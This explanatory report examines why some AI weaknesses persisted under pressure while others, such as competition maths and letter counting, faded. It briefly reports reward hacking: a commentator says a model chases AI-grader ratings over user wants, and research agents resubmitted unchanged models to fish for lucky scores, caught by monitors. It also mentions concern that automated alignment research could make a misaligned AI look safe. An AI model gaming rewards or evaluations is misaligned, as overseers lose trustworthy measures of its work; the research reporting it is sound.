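# AI Weaknesses That Persisted Under Heavy Commercial and Research Pressure

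## What it means for a weakness to persist under pressure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have uneven abilities. A model may solve competition mathematics problems and still miscount the mugs in a photograph, and how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how well a model will do it. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* recounts that Ethan Mollick, a management professor, and his co-authors named this unevenness the "jagged frontier" in 2023. "Jaggedness" has since become the usual word for it.

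In this report, a weakness persists if it lasts for years while people try to fix it, even if they later succeed. Four weaknesses have persisted, although developers, investors and researchers wanted them gone: models state falsehoods as fact, fail abstract visual puzzles, go wrong in long tasks and misjudge where things are in an image. These weaknesses cast doubt on the popular explanation that models are good at whatever their developers trained them to be good at. By December 2026 models scored close to the maximum on the best-known puzzle tests, and some laboratories had sharply cut one kind of false statement, but models remained weak in other parts of these four areas.

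### How developers make a model and measure it

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict each next word in an enormous body of text from the words before it. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates this on a small scale with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides fifteen numbered tiles into order. Bhatia writes each solved game as a sentence made up of sixteen symbols for the starting board, one symbol for every tile that moves, and a full stop when the tiles are in order. A model that learns to continue these sentences is in effect predicting the next move, though its only information about the rules comes from examples of play.

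OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pretraining text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so a model gets examples of fluent language but nothing that identifies the errors. Later stages add feedback. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka credits the original ChatGPT to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. He puts reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards at the centre of work in 2025. In this method, an automatic checking procedure called a verifier judges the answers instead, and training rewards the attempts that pass. Every stage depends on a training signal, which is the information in data or rewards that marks some outputs as better than others.

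Researchers mostly use benchmarks to find out what a model can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare one model with another and often with people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates models. It also found that some widely used benchmarks contain large shares of invalid questions, so even a score that looks sound deserves some suspicion.

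A model's capability profile is the pattern of what it does well and badly across many kinds of task. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to put these tasks on one scale. For each task they compute z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the standard deviation of human scores, a measure of how widely people differ. They cap extreme values so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't dominate the result, then use the spread of the z values across tasks as an index of jaggedness. A model with the same z value on every task would score zero, whether it performed better or worse than people.

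Morris and colleagues use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as their worked example. The model scored in roughly the top 3% of expert humans on the AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, but in roughly the bottom 16% of people on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and the numbers are meant only to illustrate the method, but "jagged" refers to this kind of gap. Models also fail on much easier questions than ARC's. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) includes a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. People find this simple, but several models from different companies get it wrong.

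### The selection explanation and its prediction

According to the selection explanation, models are strong at the abilities developers targeted and weak at those they did not. Targeting means any deliberate effort to improve an ability, through data, rewards, tools or model design.

At an investors' conference in April 2026, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy attributed jaggedness to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care" (Sequoia Capital, *Andrej Karpathy*, 2026). He gave the example of chess. Players noticed that OpenAI's models got much better at the game between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and many took this for general progress. Karpathy said the models improved because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data to the pretraining text. He was repeating something he had seen online, so the story is weak evidence, but it illustrates how one decision about data could sharply improve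 a single skill and lead outsiders to mistake this for a rise in general ability.

The two parts of Karpathy's formula support different explanations, because whether laboratories care about a task depends on the laboratories, while whether anyone can verify the result depends mostly on the task. If verifiability is the main factor, the profile of strengths and weaknesses reflects what present methods can train much more than what developers would like to train. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* argues for this explanation, noting that code and mathematics have gained more than writing or consulting, which have no clean measure of success to train against.

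Most of the funny failures that circulate online cannot settle the matter. In Karpathy's favourite example, leading models advised walking to a car wash 50 metres away, which leaves the car at home. The mistake is startling from a system that can reorganise a large codebase, but the selection explanation can easily account for it, because developers had little reason to prepare a model for questions about car washes.

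Weaknesses that developers tried to fix are more informative. If what developers target determines AI's strengths and weaknesses, the most heavily targeted weaknesses should disappear first and the neglected ones should persist. Testing this requires evidence of effort that is independent of the result. Otherwise, a defender of the explanation can say of any surviving weakness that developers must not have tried very hard, and no observation could count against the explanation.

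### Four weaknesses that people wanted fixed

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Developers wanted to fix hallucinations because customers gain little from a model if they have to check every answer. In September 2025, OpenAI called the problem "stubbornly hard to fully solve" and said it was working hard on it. That is about as direct as evidence gets that a developer was trying to fix a weakness, although it doesn't show how much OpenAI spent.

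The abstract puzzles come from ARC, a series of benchmarks that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The pressure came from researchers, who wanted to know whether a model could learn something new from a handful of examples, and from a public prize competition, rather than from a market for puzzle solutions. This weakness did not persist. In Morris and colleagues' figures, Gemini 3 Pro scores above the human average on the puzzles where its predecessor scored well below it.

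Long autonomous tasks are jobs that an AI agent, a model acting through software tools, must carry out over many steps without a person directing each one. Investors and software companies wanted agents that could do this because an agent that needs constant supervision saves little labour. Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026) reports that Sonya Huang of Sequoia declared 2026 the year of agents at the April conference. This is better evidence of commercial demand than of what the laboratories were doing to meet it. Helen Toner's October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, describes an early example of the weakness, in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop for its staff and Claude sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

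Spatial reasoning covers judgments about where things are, how they connect and what changes when they move. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) name robotics, manufacturing and design among the uses that need a model to keep going back to an image as it reasons. These uses show that the ability would be valuable, but not that any developer paid for it. In the paper's July 2026 tests, people solved nearly every item, while every model failed most of them. *FlowBench* (2026), a November test of spatial questions, had more mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than the human participants on the photographs, though people still led every base model on the simulated scenes. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

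### Demand, spending and signal

A weakness "under pressure" may be one that people wanted to fix, one they spent money on fixing, or one for which they had a signal to train on. A weakness can meet one of these conditions without the others.

Demand is the easiest kind of pressure to find. Toner gives the example of planning a child's summer, which involves comparing day camps and week-long camps, reading reviews, and fitting around friends' plans. Plenty of parents would hand this job to an AI, and it doesn't take great intellect, but it is hard to say what an automatic grader should reward.

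Spending helps more, because developers can pay people to build the missing graders and practice tasks, but building them is slow. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that developers must construct most reinforcement-learning tasks from scratch, often with a lot of labour. A large budget for a hard-to-grade ability may therefore produce only a modest amount of usable practice.

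In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy set out three conditions for practice to be usable: a model must be able to start a new attempt, it must be able to make a great many attempts, and an automated process must reward each one. A coding exercise with built-in tests meets all three. A year of running a real shop does badly on the first two, because nobody can restart the year and few years are available for practice.

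A training signal can also be available when the spending is missing, as the selection explanation predicts. Karpathy told the April audience that some valuable training environments could be built but that the laboratories had not included them.

An ability may improve without a training signal of its own if training on other tasks carries over to it. One of the two questions Toner raises in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* is how far gains in automatically graded subjects would spill over into other subjects. The more they spill over, the less a missing signal can explain why a weakness persists.

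### Three readings of a weakness that lasts

A weakness may persist through years of work because the effort never became a usable training signal. With hallucination, for example, OpenAI observes that most benchmarks count only correct answers. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while a model that declines to answer or admits it does not know gets nothing. A laboratory could therefore want fewer false statements and still tune its models to benchmarks that favour guessing. On this reading, the selection explanation still holds if it is amended to say that targeting a weakness works as long as it reaches the model as a signal. The weakness should then diminish soon after someone supplies that signal. Some companies are working on this assumption. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a conference talk, presents a method that turns written grading criteria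 into rewards for tasks with no simple right answer.

Or the ability may be intrinsically difficult, meaning that current learning systems need a great deal of data or computation, or some new method, to acquire it, however much anyone wants it. The idea is older than language models. Morris and colleagues trace it to Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation compared with basic perception. OpenAI's article contains a neat case of difficulty that no training signal can cure. Label millions of pet photographs with each animal's birthday, and a learning system will still fail to predict the birthdays of new pets, because nothing in a picture gives the date away. The labels are perfect and there is no pattern to learn. (A model can still abstain, which is why OpenAI denies that hallucination is inevitable. A lack of knowledge and a habit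 of bluffing are different weaknesses, and they may have different causes.)

It is often hard to tell from the failures whether a weakness comes from difficulty or a missing signal. Zhang and colleagues found that giving models more room to reason barely narrowed the gap with people, and that letting them write their own image-analysis code narrowed it but did not close it. Both results suggest a problem that more thinking time would not fix. The paper proposes both new model designs and new training objectives, which address different possible causes. If the cause is the design, the weakness is an architectural limit that more or better training cannot remove, but if the cause is the objective, the same design might do well with different training.

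The remaining possibility is that a low score reflects how the test was built. Some benchmark builders use adversarial selection, which means they keep the questions that existing models get wrong. The best-known case is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. Its organisers tried every question on leading models and discarded those that a model could answer. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that this is why the first scores were so much lower than those on other tests. Stanford HAI reports that scores on the exam rose steeply within a year. Kelly and colleagues likewise kept an opening question only if at least one model on their panel had failed it at least once in four tries. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, says that its last step serves only to keep the test challenging for the models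 under evaluation, while its other checks establish that a question is clear and has a single answer.

The failures are still real, since the models did get those questions wrong and people can answer the ones in the perception tests. But the filter makes such failures look more common than they are. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' study answered nearly all of the questions correctly on a single try, even after the filtering, and their scores dropped mainly when they had to be right every time. The filter can also distort the history. If researchers retire each test as models master it and build the next from whatever models still get wrong, the newest test will always show a large gap, even while the underlying weakness is shrinking.

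## How effort is turned into improvement

Suppose users complain that a coding assistant keeps getting leap years wrong. To fix this, the developer has to collect date problems that the model fails, so that it can measure the failure rate, and then write thousands more for training, each with tests that only a correct program should pass. The developer trains the model on these and checks it on problems it hasn't seen. Most attempts to fix a specific weakness follow a similar loop, and the effort can be wasted at any step.

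Work on a failure can't begin until someone notices it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes them slow to observe.

The measure may then miss the ability that people care about. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste (the ability to choose good projects), tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the test's developers suspected that citation speed was a flawed proxy for taste. A model trained to predict it might learn only which papers become popular.

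Verifiers have a similar weakness, because they check only what their builders thought to check. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year will pass tests for 2000 and 2024 but give the wrong answer for 1900. The blogger Alperen Keles argues that the choice of tests is subjective, and doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system.

During training, a model can learn to exploit these gaps and earn the reward without doing what the designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. In November 2026, Mowshowitz complained in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression and not a measurement, but a faulty verifier would tend to produce that behavior.

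A high score on the final test can also be a poor guide to how the model will do on new problems, if the practice problems resemble the test closely enough. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) suspects in *ARC-AGI-3* that synthetic practice puzzles undermined its first two benchmarks in this way.

### What a model learns from a group of attempts

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model might be asked to write a program that counts the days between two dates. The model writes 16 programs, and a verifier runs each one against a set of tests. Three pass and get a reward of 1, while the other 13 get 0.

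A common version of the method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each reward with the group's average. The average here is 3/16, or 0.1875, so each passing program gets 1 − 0.1875 = 0.8125 and each failing one gets −0.1875. Many implementations also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which only rescales these values. The training step then makes the text of the three passing programs more likely and the text of the others slightly less likely. This applies to the whole of each attempt, including any mistake that did not affect the result. Over thousands of problems, the effects of such accidents tend to cancel out, and training strengthens the patterns that lead to correct programs.

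This only works if some attempts succeed. If a model solves a problem with probability p and makes G independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^G. With p = 0.2 and G = 16, that is about 97%. With p = 0.0001, it is about 0.16%, or one group in 625. In the other 624 groups, every reward equals the average of 0, so every attempt gets a value of 0. The developer has paid for 16 attempts that give no direction for changing the model.

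A group in which every attempt succeeds is just as useless, because the average is 1 and every value is again zero. This happens in about 85% of groups of 16 at p = 0.99. The useful problems are therefore those that a model solves only some of the time.

If a model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt, p, is 0.0001, a developer would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. It usually makes more sense to raise p, for example by giving the model easier versions of the problem or worked solutions to imitate. Partial credit also helps, because if sixteen failing programs pass different numbers of tests, they earn different rewards and training can favor the better ones.

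A weakness can therefore survive heavy spending on a perfect verifier and then disappear quickly. Outsiders could easily mistake the long delay for neglect. Raising p from 0.0001 to 0.01 would barely change a benchmark score, since the model would still fail 99 times in 100. But the share of groups containing a success would rise from 0.16% to about 15%, and training that had been almost entirely wasted would start to work.

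### The case for verifiability, and its gaps

The AI researcher Jason Wei gives the boldest version of the selection explanation in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Many tasks, like sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that all tasks "possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved by AI". A task is more verifiable, in his sense, when people agree on what a good solution is and when checks are fast, can be run in bulk, track real quality closely, and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Some tasks are hard to verify. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a new diet in a minute, but finding out whether it works takes years.

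Wei also notes that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests. Verifiability therefore depends partly on how much work developers put into it, which brings his law closer to the view that models are good at what laboratories care about.

His evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them so far. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he also notes, a benchmark that wasn't easy to verify would struggle to become popular, so few cases could have counted against the law. The law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so it isn't refuted when AI fails at a verifiable task for years. For example, a computer can instantly check a finished grid in the first ARC benchmark, yet AI struggled with the puzzles from 2019 to 2024.

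Karpathy applies the same idea to jobs in *Verifiability*. He argues that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether someone could write down the steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now the best predictor is whether a machine can check the result, because a model can then practise the task. Improvement on other tasks, he says, has to come from imitation, or from generalisation with "fingers crossed".

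It is unclear whether practice gives a model new abilities or sharpens those it already has, and this is a serious difficulty for the argument. Rewards only reinforce attempts that the model already makes. If training raises p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 0.0001 to 0.2, users will see a new ability, though the old model would have had a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. Sharpening on that scale is as good as a new ability for most practical purposes, but it cannot begin where p is effectively zero.

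The evidence is mixed. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that as of March 2026 models without extended reasoning still did poorly on the first ARC benchmark, years after such models were introduced, and that the breakthrough came with models that reason at length before answering. This suggests that training added something, but the reasoning models also spend much more computation on each puzzle, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, checks them and builds on the best. It has produced new mathematical results, so guessing and checking can reach answers that nobody had before. As Wei says, though, this can be seen as overfitting to a single problem, and the model does not gain a skill it can use on the next one.

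The ARC Prize Foundation's account adds that models need enough knowledge of the domain. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls a domain "reliably automatable, with no new science needed" if the pretraining text covers it sufficiently and the task provides a verifiable feedback signal. In a later paper, the foundation requires feedback that measures correctness exactly. Both conditions cost money to meet, so Chollet and colleagues describe automation as "a function of the societal willingness to invest". This is the strongest version of the selection explanation, because it can account for models staying weak at a verifiable task. They may know too little about the domain for practice to get started.

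However, nobody has specified how much coverage is sufficient. If coverage counts as sufficient only when the model succeeds, the condition can never be proven wrong. A fair test would measure coverage before training and predict the result. Chollet and colleagues also limit their claim by noting that human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge as AI reasoning does. They hold that AI still needs new ideas to separate reasoning from knowledge, so even on their account, money alone will not remove every weakness.

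### AI agents that run the loop

An experiment that Chen and colleagues published in August 2026 shows how well targeting can work when the measures already exist. They chose ten failures, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce each one in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would search the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and post the score where the other agents could build on it.

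Each failure had three to five benchmarks. Progress on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement achieved, (new score − old score)/(1 − old score), so a model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 had achieved half the possible improvement. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate monitor read their code before each run.

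The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. It was 40% for hallucination, which here meant claims that a supplied document did not support. For every failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held in models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception across several runs, compared with an average of 20% for the human proposals. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results.

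In a further trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and with some 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%. These scores come from the same kind of automated audit that the agent was trying to improve results on, so they may overstate its success.

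The loop still failed in familiar ways. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a lucky score. None of these runs became a reported method. All ten chosen methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The safeguard against lost abilities could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it could not tell a real loss of this size from noise.

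About three-quarters of the methods trained a model partly on its own outputs. The models had no stronger model to imitate, so much of the improvement probably came from making their existing good behaviour more frequent. Chen and colleagues also excluded benchmarks on which a model started below 0.05 or above 0.9, partly because a score near zero might reflect a missing ability. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the cases most likely to be intrinsically difficult. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that targeting works quickly on failures that are measurable and partly solved, but it provides almost no evidence about other failures.

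### Research judgement without a clean measure

Much of alignment research has no benchmark for agents to optimise. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating this research could lead researchers to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents doing the work never try to sabotage it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of this work, judging which of two safety research proposals is better. No program can check the answer, so ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals. Before any discussion, their preferences matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement reached 68% on judgements they held with strong confidence.

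The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one confident researcher saw a clear difference in quality. Baig and colleagues estimate that human experts would get 77% of them right. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, narrowly better than chance, and no other model's score was distinguishable from guessing. The lack of a training signal could explain these results as well as the difficulty of the task could, because a reward based on the researchers' first impressions would have been close to random. At least one cause looks fixable. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, and on 18 pairs written for the same question, accuracy rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question.

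Models do much better at a related skill, designing experiments whose results can be scored. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research problems, had a fixed coding agent carry them out, and measured how much computation each model needed to match the best human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Progress did not speed up when judged by final performance instead. Wei and Karpathy would predict the contrast with TASTE, but the tests also differ in that models in TasteVal saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, while models in TASTE had to judge a plan before anyone had tried it.

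Noisy human ratings are probably not the whole reason for the low TASTE scores. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoided ratings by giving models the research literature up to 2025 and comparing the models' proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. A field's publications are an imperfect guide to what was worth doing, so a model could lose points for a good idea that nobody pursued.

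## Weaknesses that disappeared quickly once developers worked on them

Models often fail a well-known test one year and pass it soon afterwards. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) looked at 52 benchmarks and found that, by March 2026, at least one family of models had scored above 80% on 27 of them. Most of the other 25 were recent, with 15 released in 2025 and eight in 2024. A weakness that lasts for many years is an exception, and it means little unless compared with weaknesses that didn't last.

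Five weaknesses were once favourite examples of what AI could not do: competition mathematics, operating a computer through its screen, counting the letters in a word, multi-digit arithmetic, and drawing hands and lettering. The weakness in mathematics is almost completely gone, and the one in computer use is mostly gone. The record on letter counting, the most famous of the five, is much less clear-cut.

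### Competition mathematics and FrontierMath

A math contest problem takes many steps, and one slip can ruin the solution, but early chatbots did hardly any working before they began their answers. Developers responded with reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* reports that in mid-2024 models could solve only the easiest problems in a group of high-school contests. A year later, xAI's Grok 4 scored 88% across those contests.

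At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Google's model scored 35 points, compared with the 28 that earned silver in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The medals were weaker evidence of progress than the headlines suggested. As Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

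FrontierMath Tier 4 gives a fuller record. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assembled 50 research-level math problems and kept 48 private. The hardest FrontierMath problems would take a specialist days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point, and anything else earns zero.

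OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score on the day FrontierMath Tier 4 was announced in July 2025, solving three of 48 problems, or 6.25%, according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold. In October, GPT-5 Pro solved six, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in early 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 88% in June, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September, solving 40 of the 41 private problems then in the set.

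Changes to the test make this rise look slightly larger than it was. In November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem, because they kept running out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that all scores were higher on the new version.

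Most of the rise to 97.6% remains even after a rough, generous correction for the faulty problems. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems. If all 19 faulty ones were among those it missed, it had solved 18 of 29 sound problems, or 62%. On the same assumption, o4-mini's three solutions come to about 10%.

OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had both the problems and the solutions for 28 of the original 48, so it is reasonable to wonder whether its models had trained on them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it had never seen. The difference was not statistically significant, but it runs the wrong way for the suspicion. Anthropic's 88% also came without OpenAI's special access. (In one case GPT-5.4 Pro does seem to have taken a shortcut, through a 2011 preprint that the problem's author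 hadn't known about. Looking up papers is allowed.)

It is harder to say what the developers changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is too general to identify specific changes. The harness, the software around a model in a test, can also affect scores a great deal. AgentWiki reports that Google's "AI co-mathematician", which coordinates several agents, scored 48% on Tier 4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own scored 19%.

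The ability extends beyond Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best model got six or seven of ten research-level problems basically right in June 2026. Models still have much room to improve. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave models 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and $300 to spend on each, and GPT-6 Astra settled 3% of them. People had not solved those problems either, so the low score does not show that the old weakness persists.

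### Operating a computer

An agent that operates a computer looks at a screenshot, decides where to click or what to type, and repeats this until the job is done. It can fail by misjudging where a small button is, or by taking one wrong step in a long sequence. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of such jobs, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 61.4% by September 2025.

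OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra suggest that failures to find the right place on a screen have receded more than failures to complete whole jobs. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screenshot, it scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer test made up of complete jobs, it scored 72.6% even with partial credit, up from 65.7%. OpenAI says that it combined advances in computer use with "targeted training for professional environments". Developers seldom describe their targeting so openly, though the phrase doesn't indicate its scale.

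### Why letters are hard to count

The question "how many r's are in strawberry?", to which the correct answer is three, became a running joke in the summer of 2024. By late August, readers were sharing answers under Language Log's post *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), and one of them had got the answer "one" from GPT-3.5. That December, *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reported that most models gave the answer as two.

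The usual explanation is that a language model receives numbers instead of letters. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, chunks of a few characters, and replaces each with a number. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and cuts it differently in capitals. The word "apple" has 11 entries in the same tokenizer's vocabulary. A model has to infer the spelling of each token from indirect evidence.

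*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving eight open models the same character-level tasks on English words and on random strings of the same length. If models relied on familiarity, the random strings should have been harder, but 23 of the 25 statistically significant differences favoured them. A tokenizer cuts random strings into smaller chunks, about 1.9 characters each compared with 3.2 for English, so fewer letters are hidden inside each chunk.

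Tokenization can't be the whole explanation. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) fed words to models one character at a time, and their counting did not improve. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) found that the number of tokens in a word barely correlated with whether a model counted its letters correctly. Word length and the size of the correct count mattered more.

Models often have the information but fail to use it, which may reconcile these results. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read a word's first, last and most frequent letters from the internal states of 16 open models. The classifiers succeeded even when the prompt contained no question about spelling, and about 70% of this signal was present in the tokens' initial representations, before the model had processed them. Asking about a letter produced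 a second signal late in the processing, and this signal was stronger in larger models.

To give a small model easier access to letters, Rabe and colleagues added each token's spelling to its initial representation. The model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, but it still had to learn how to use the letters and could not reverse a single word.

### Strawberry and cranberry

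Developers can patch a model's answer to the specific question people complained about, or they can make a general repair to the ability, so that the model also correctly answers questions nobody has complained about yet. Testers can find out which has happened by changing a question's surface details while keeping the task the same.

Since 2024 there has been a fix for letter counting, in which the chatbot writes the word out letter by letter and then counts. This works for any word, but only if the chatbot does both steps. The *Primer* found that GPT-4 gave the right answer when a user asked for the two steps in turn, and that OpenAI's o1-preview did them without being asked, taking about 22 seconds.

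ChatGPT often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Dataconomy (2025) found it still answering "two" after the release of GPT-5.2 that December. On April 28, 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that it could "at long last" count them correctly. Users promptly asked about "cranberry", which also has three, and one user got the answer "one". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026) tested both words on GPT-5.5, which answered three for "strawberry" and two for "cranberry".

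9to5Google reported suspicions that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer. Outsiders can't check this, and extra training on one famous question would look much the same to a user. Either way, the improvement did not carry over to the name of another berry. Errors on other words continued into June, when *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) noted that Google's AI Overview still gave answers that put p's in "Google".

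The original question no longer works as a test. When the vendor Opper put it to four 2026 models, all of them answered correctly, and Claude Fable 5 added that the question was famous for tripping up other models. Results on broader tests are more mixed. In Uzan and Pinter's study, GPT-4o already counted letters correctly 89% of the time, but it found the position of a given letter only 63% to 65% of the time. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that several small open models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing on counting. The larger models tested by Larni and colleagues mostly scored above 90% when asked for the length of a word, but none scored above 6.75% when asked for the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words. Those were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so that figure may not hold for the leading models.

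OpenAI ran a similar check on a very different skill, turning known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests this skill, but the flaws were old enough that the model might have seen them in training. OpenAI then built a new version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new flaws may also have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop, but the original scores clearly overstated what either model could do with recent flaws.

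### Arithmetic, hands and lettering

In December 2024, *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* still listed simple arithmetic among the things language models get wrong. Tokenization can cause trouble here too. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7, but 34567 into 345 and 67. To add the two numbers, a model has to line up digits that sit at different positions in their chunks.

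A model that can run code avoids these problems by using Python for the sum, as Epoch AI allows in FrontierMath. Uzan and Pinter mention the same remedy for counting letters. The model's own arithmetic may be no better than before, but unlike a patch, the fix works for every number. Whether it counts as a repair depends on whether one is judging the model or the product people use.

In 2022 and 2023, people often joked about the extra fingers and garbled lettering in AI-generated images. Garbled lettering may share a cause with miscounted letters, since a generator that receives its instructions as tokens doesn't receive the spelling of the words it has to draw. The *‘LM tokenization’ directory*, a research bibliography, includes a 2024 paper that proposes a text encoder designed to draw text accurately. Garbled lettering was still easy to find in August 2025, when Language Log's *Chain of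 thought hallucination?* shared a map of the United States that GPT-5 had drawn. The states had the right shapes, but Oregon was labelled "Onegon". Most people have judged both problems from pictures that circulated online. These pictures show that a failure can happen but not how often, so they are poor evidence of how quickly either problem went away.

### Could anyone have predicted the fast cases?

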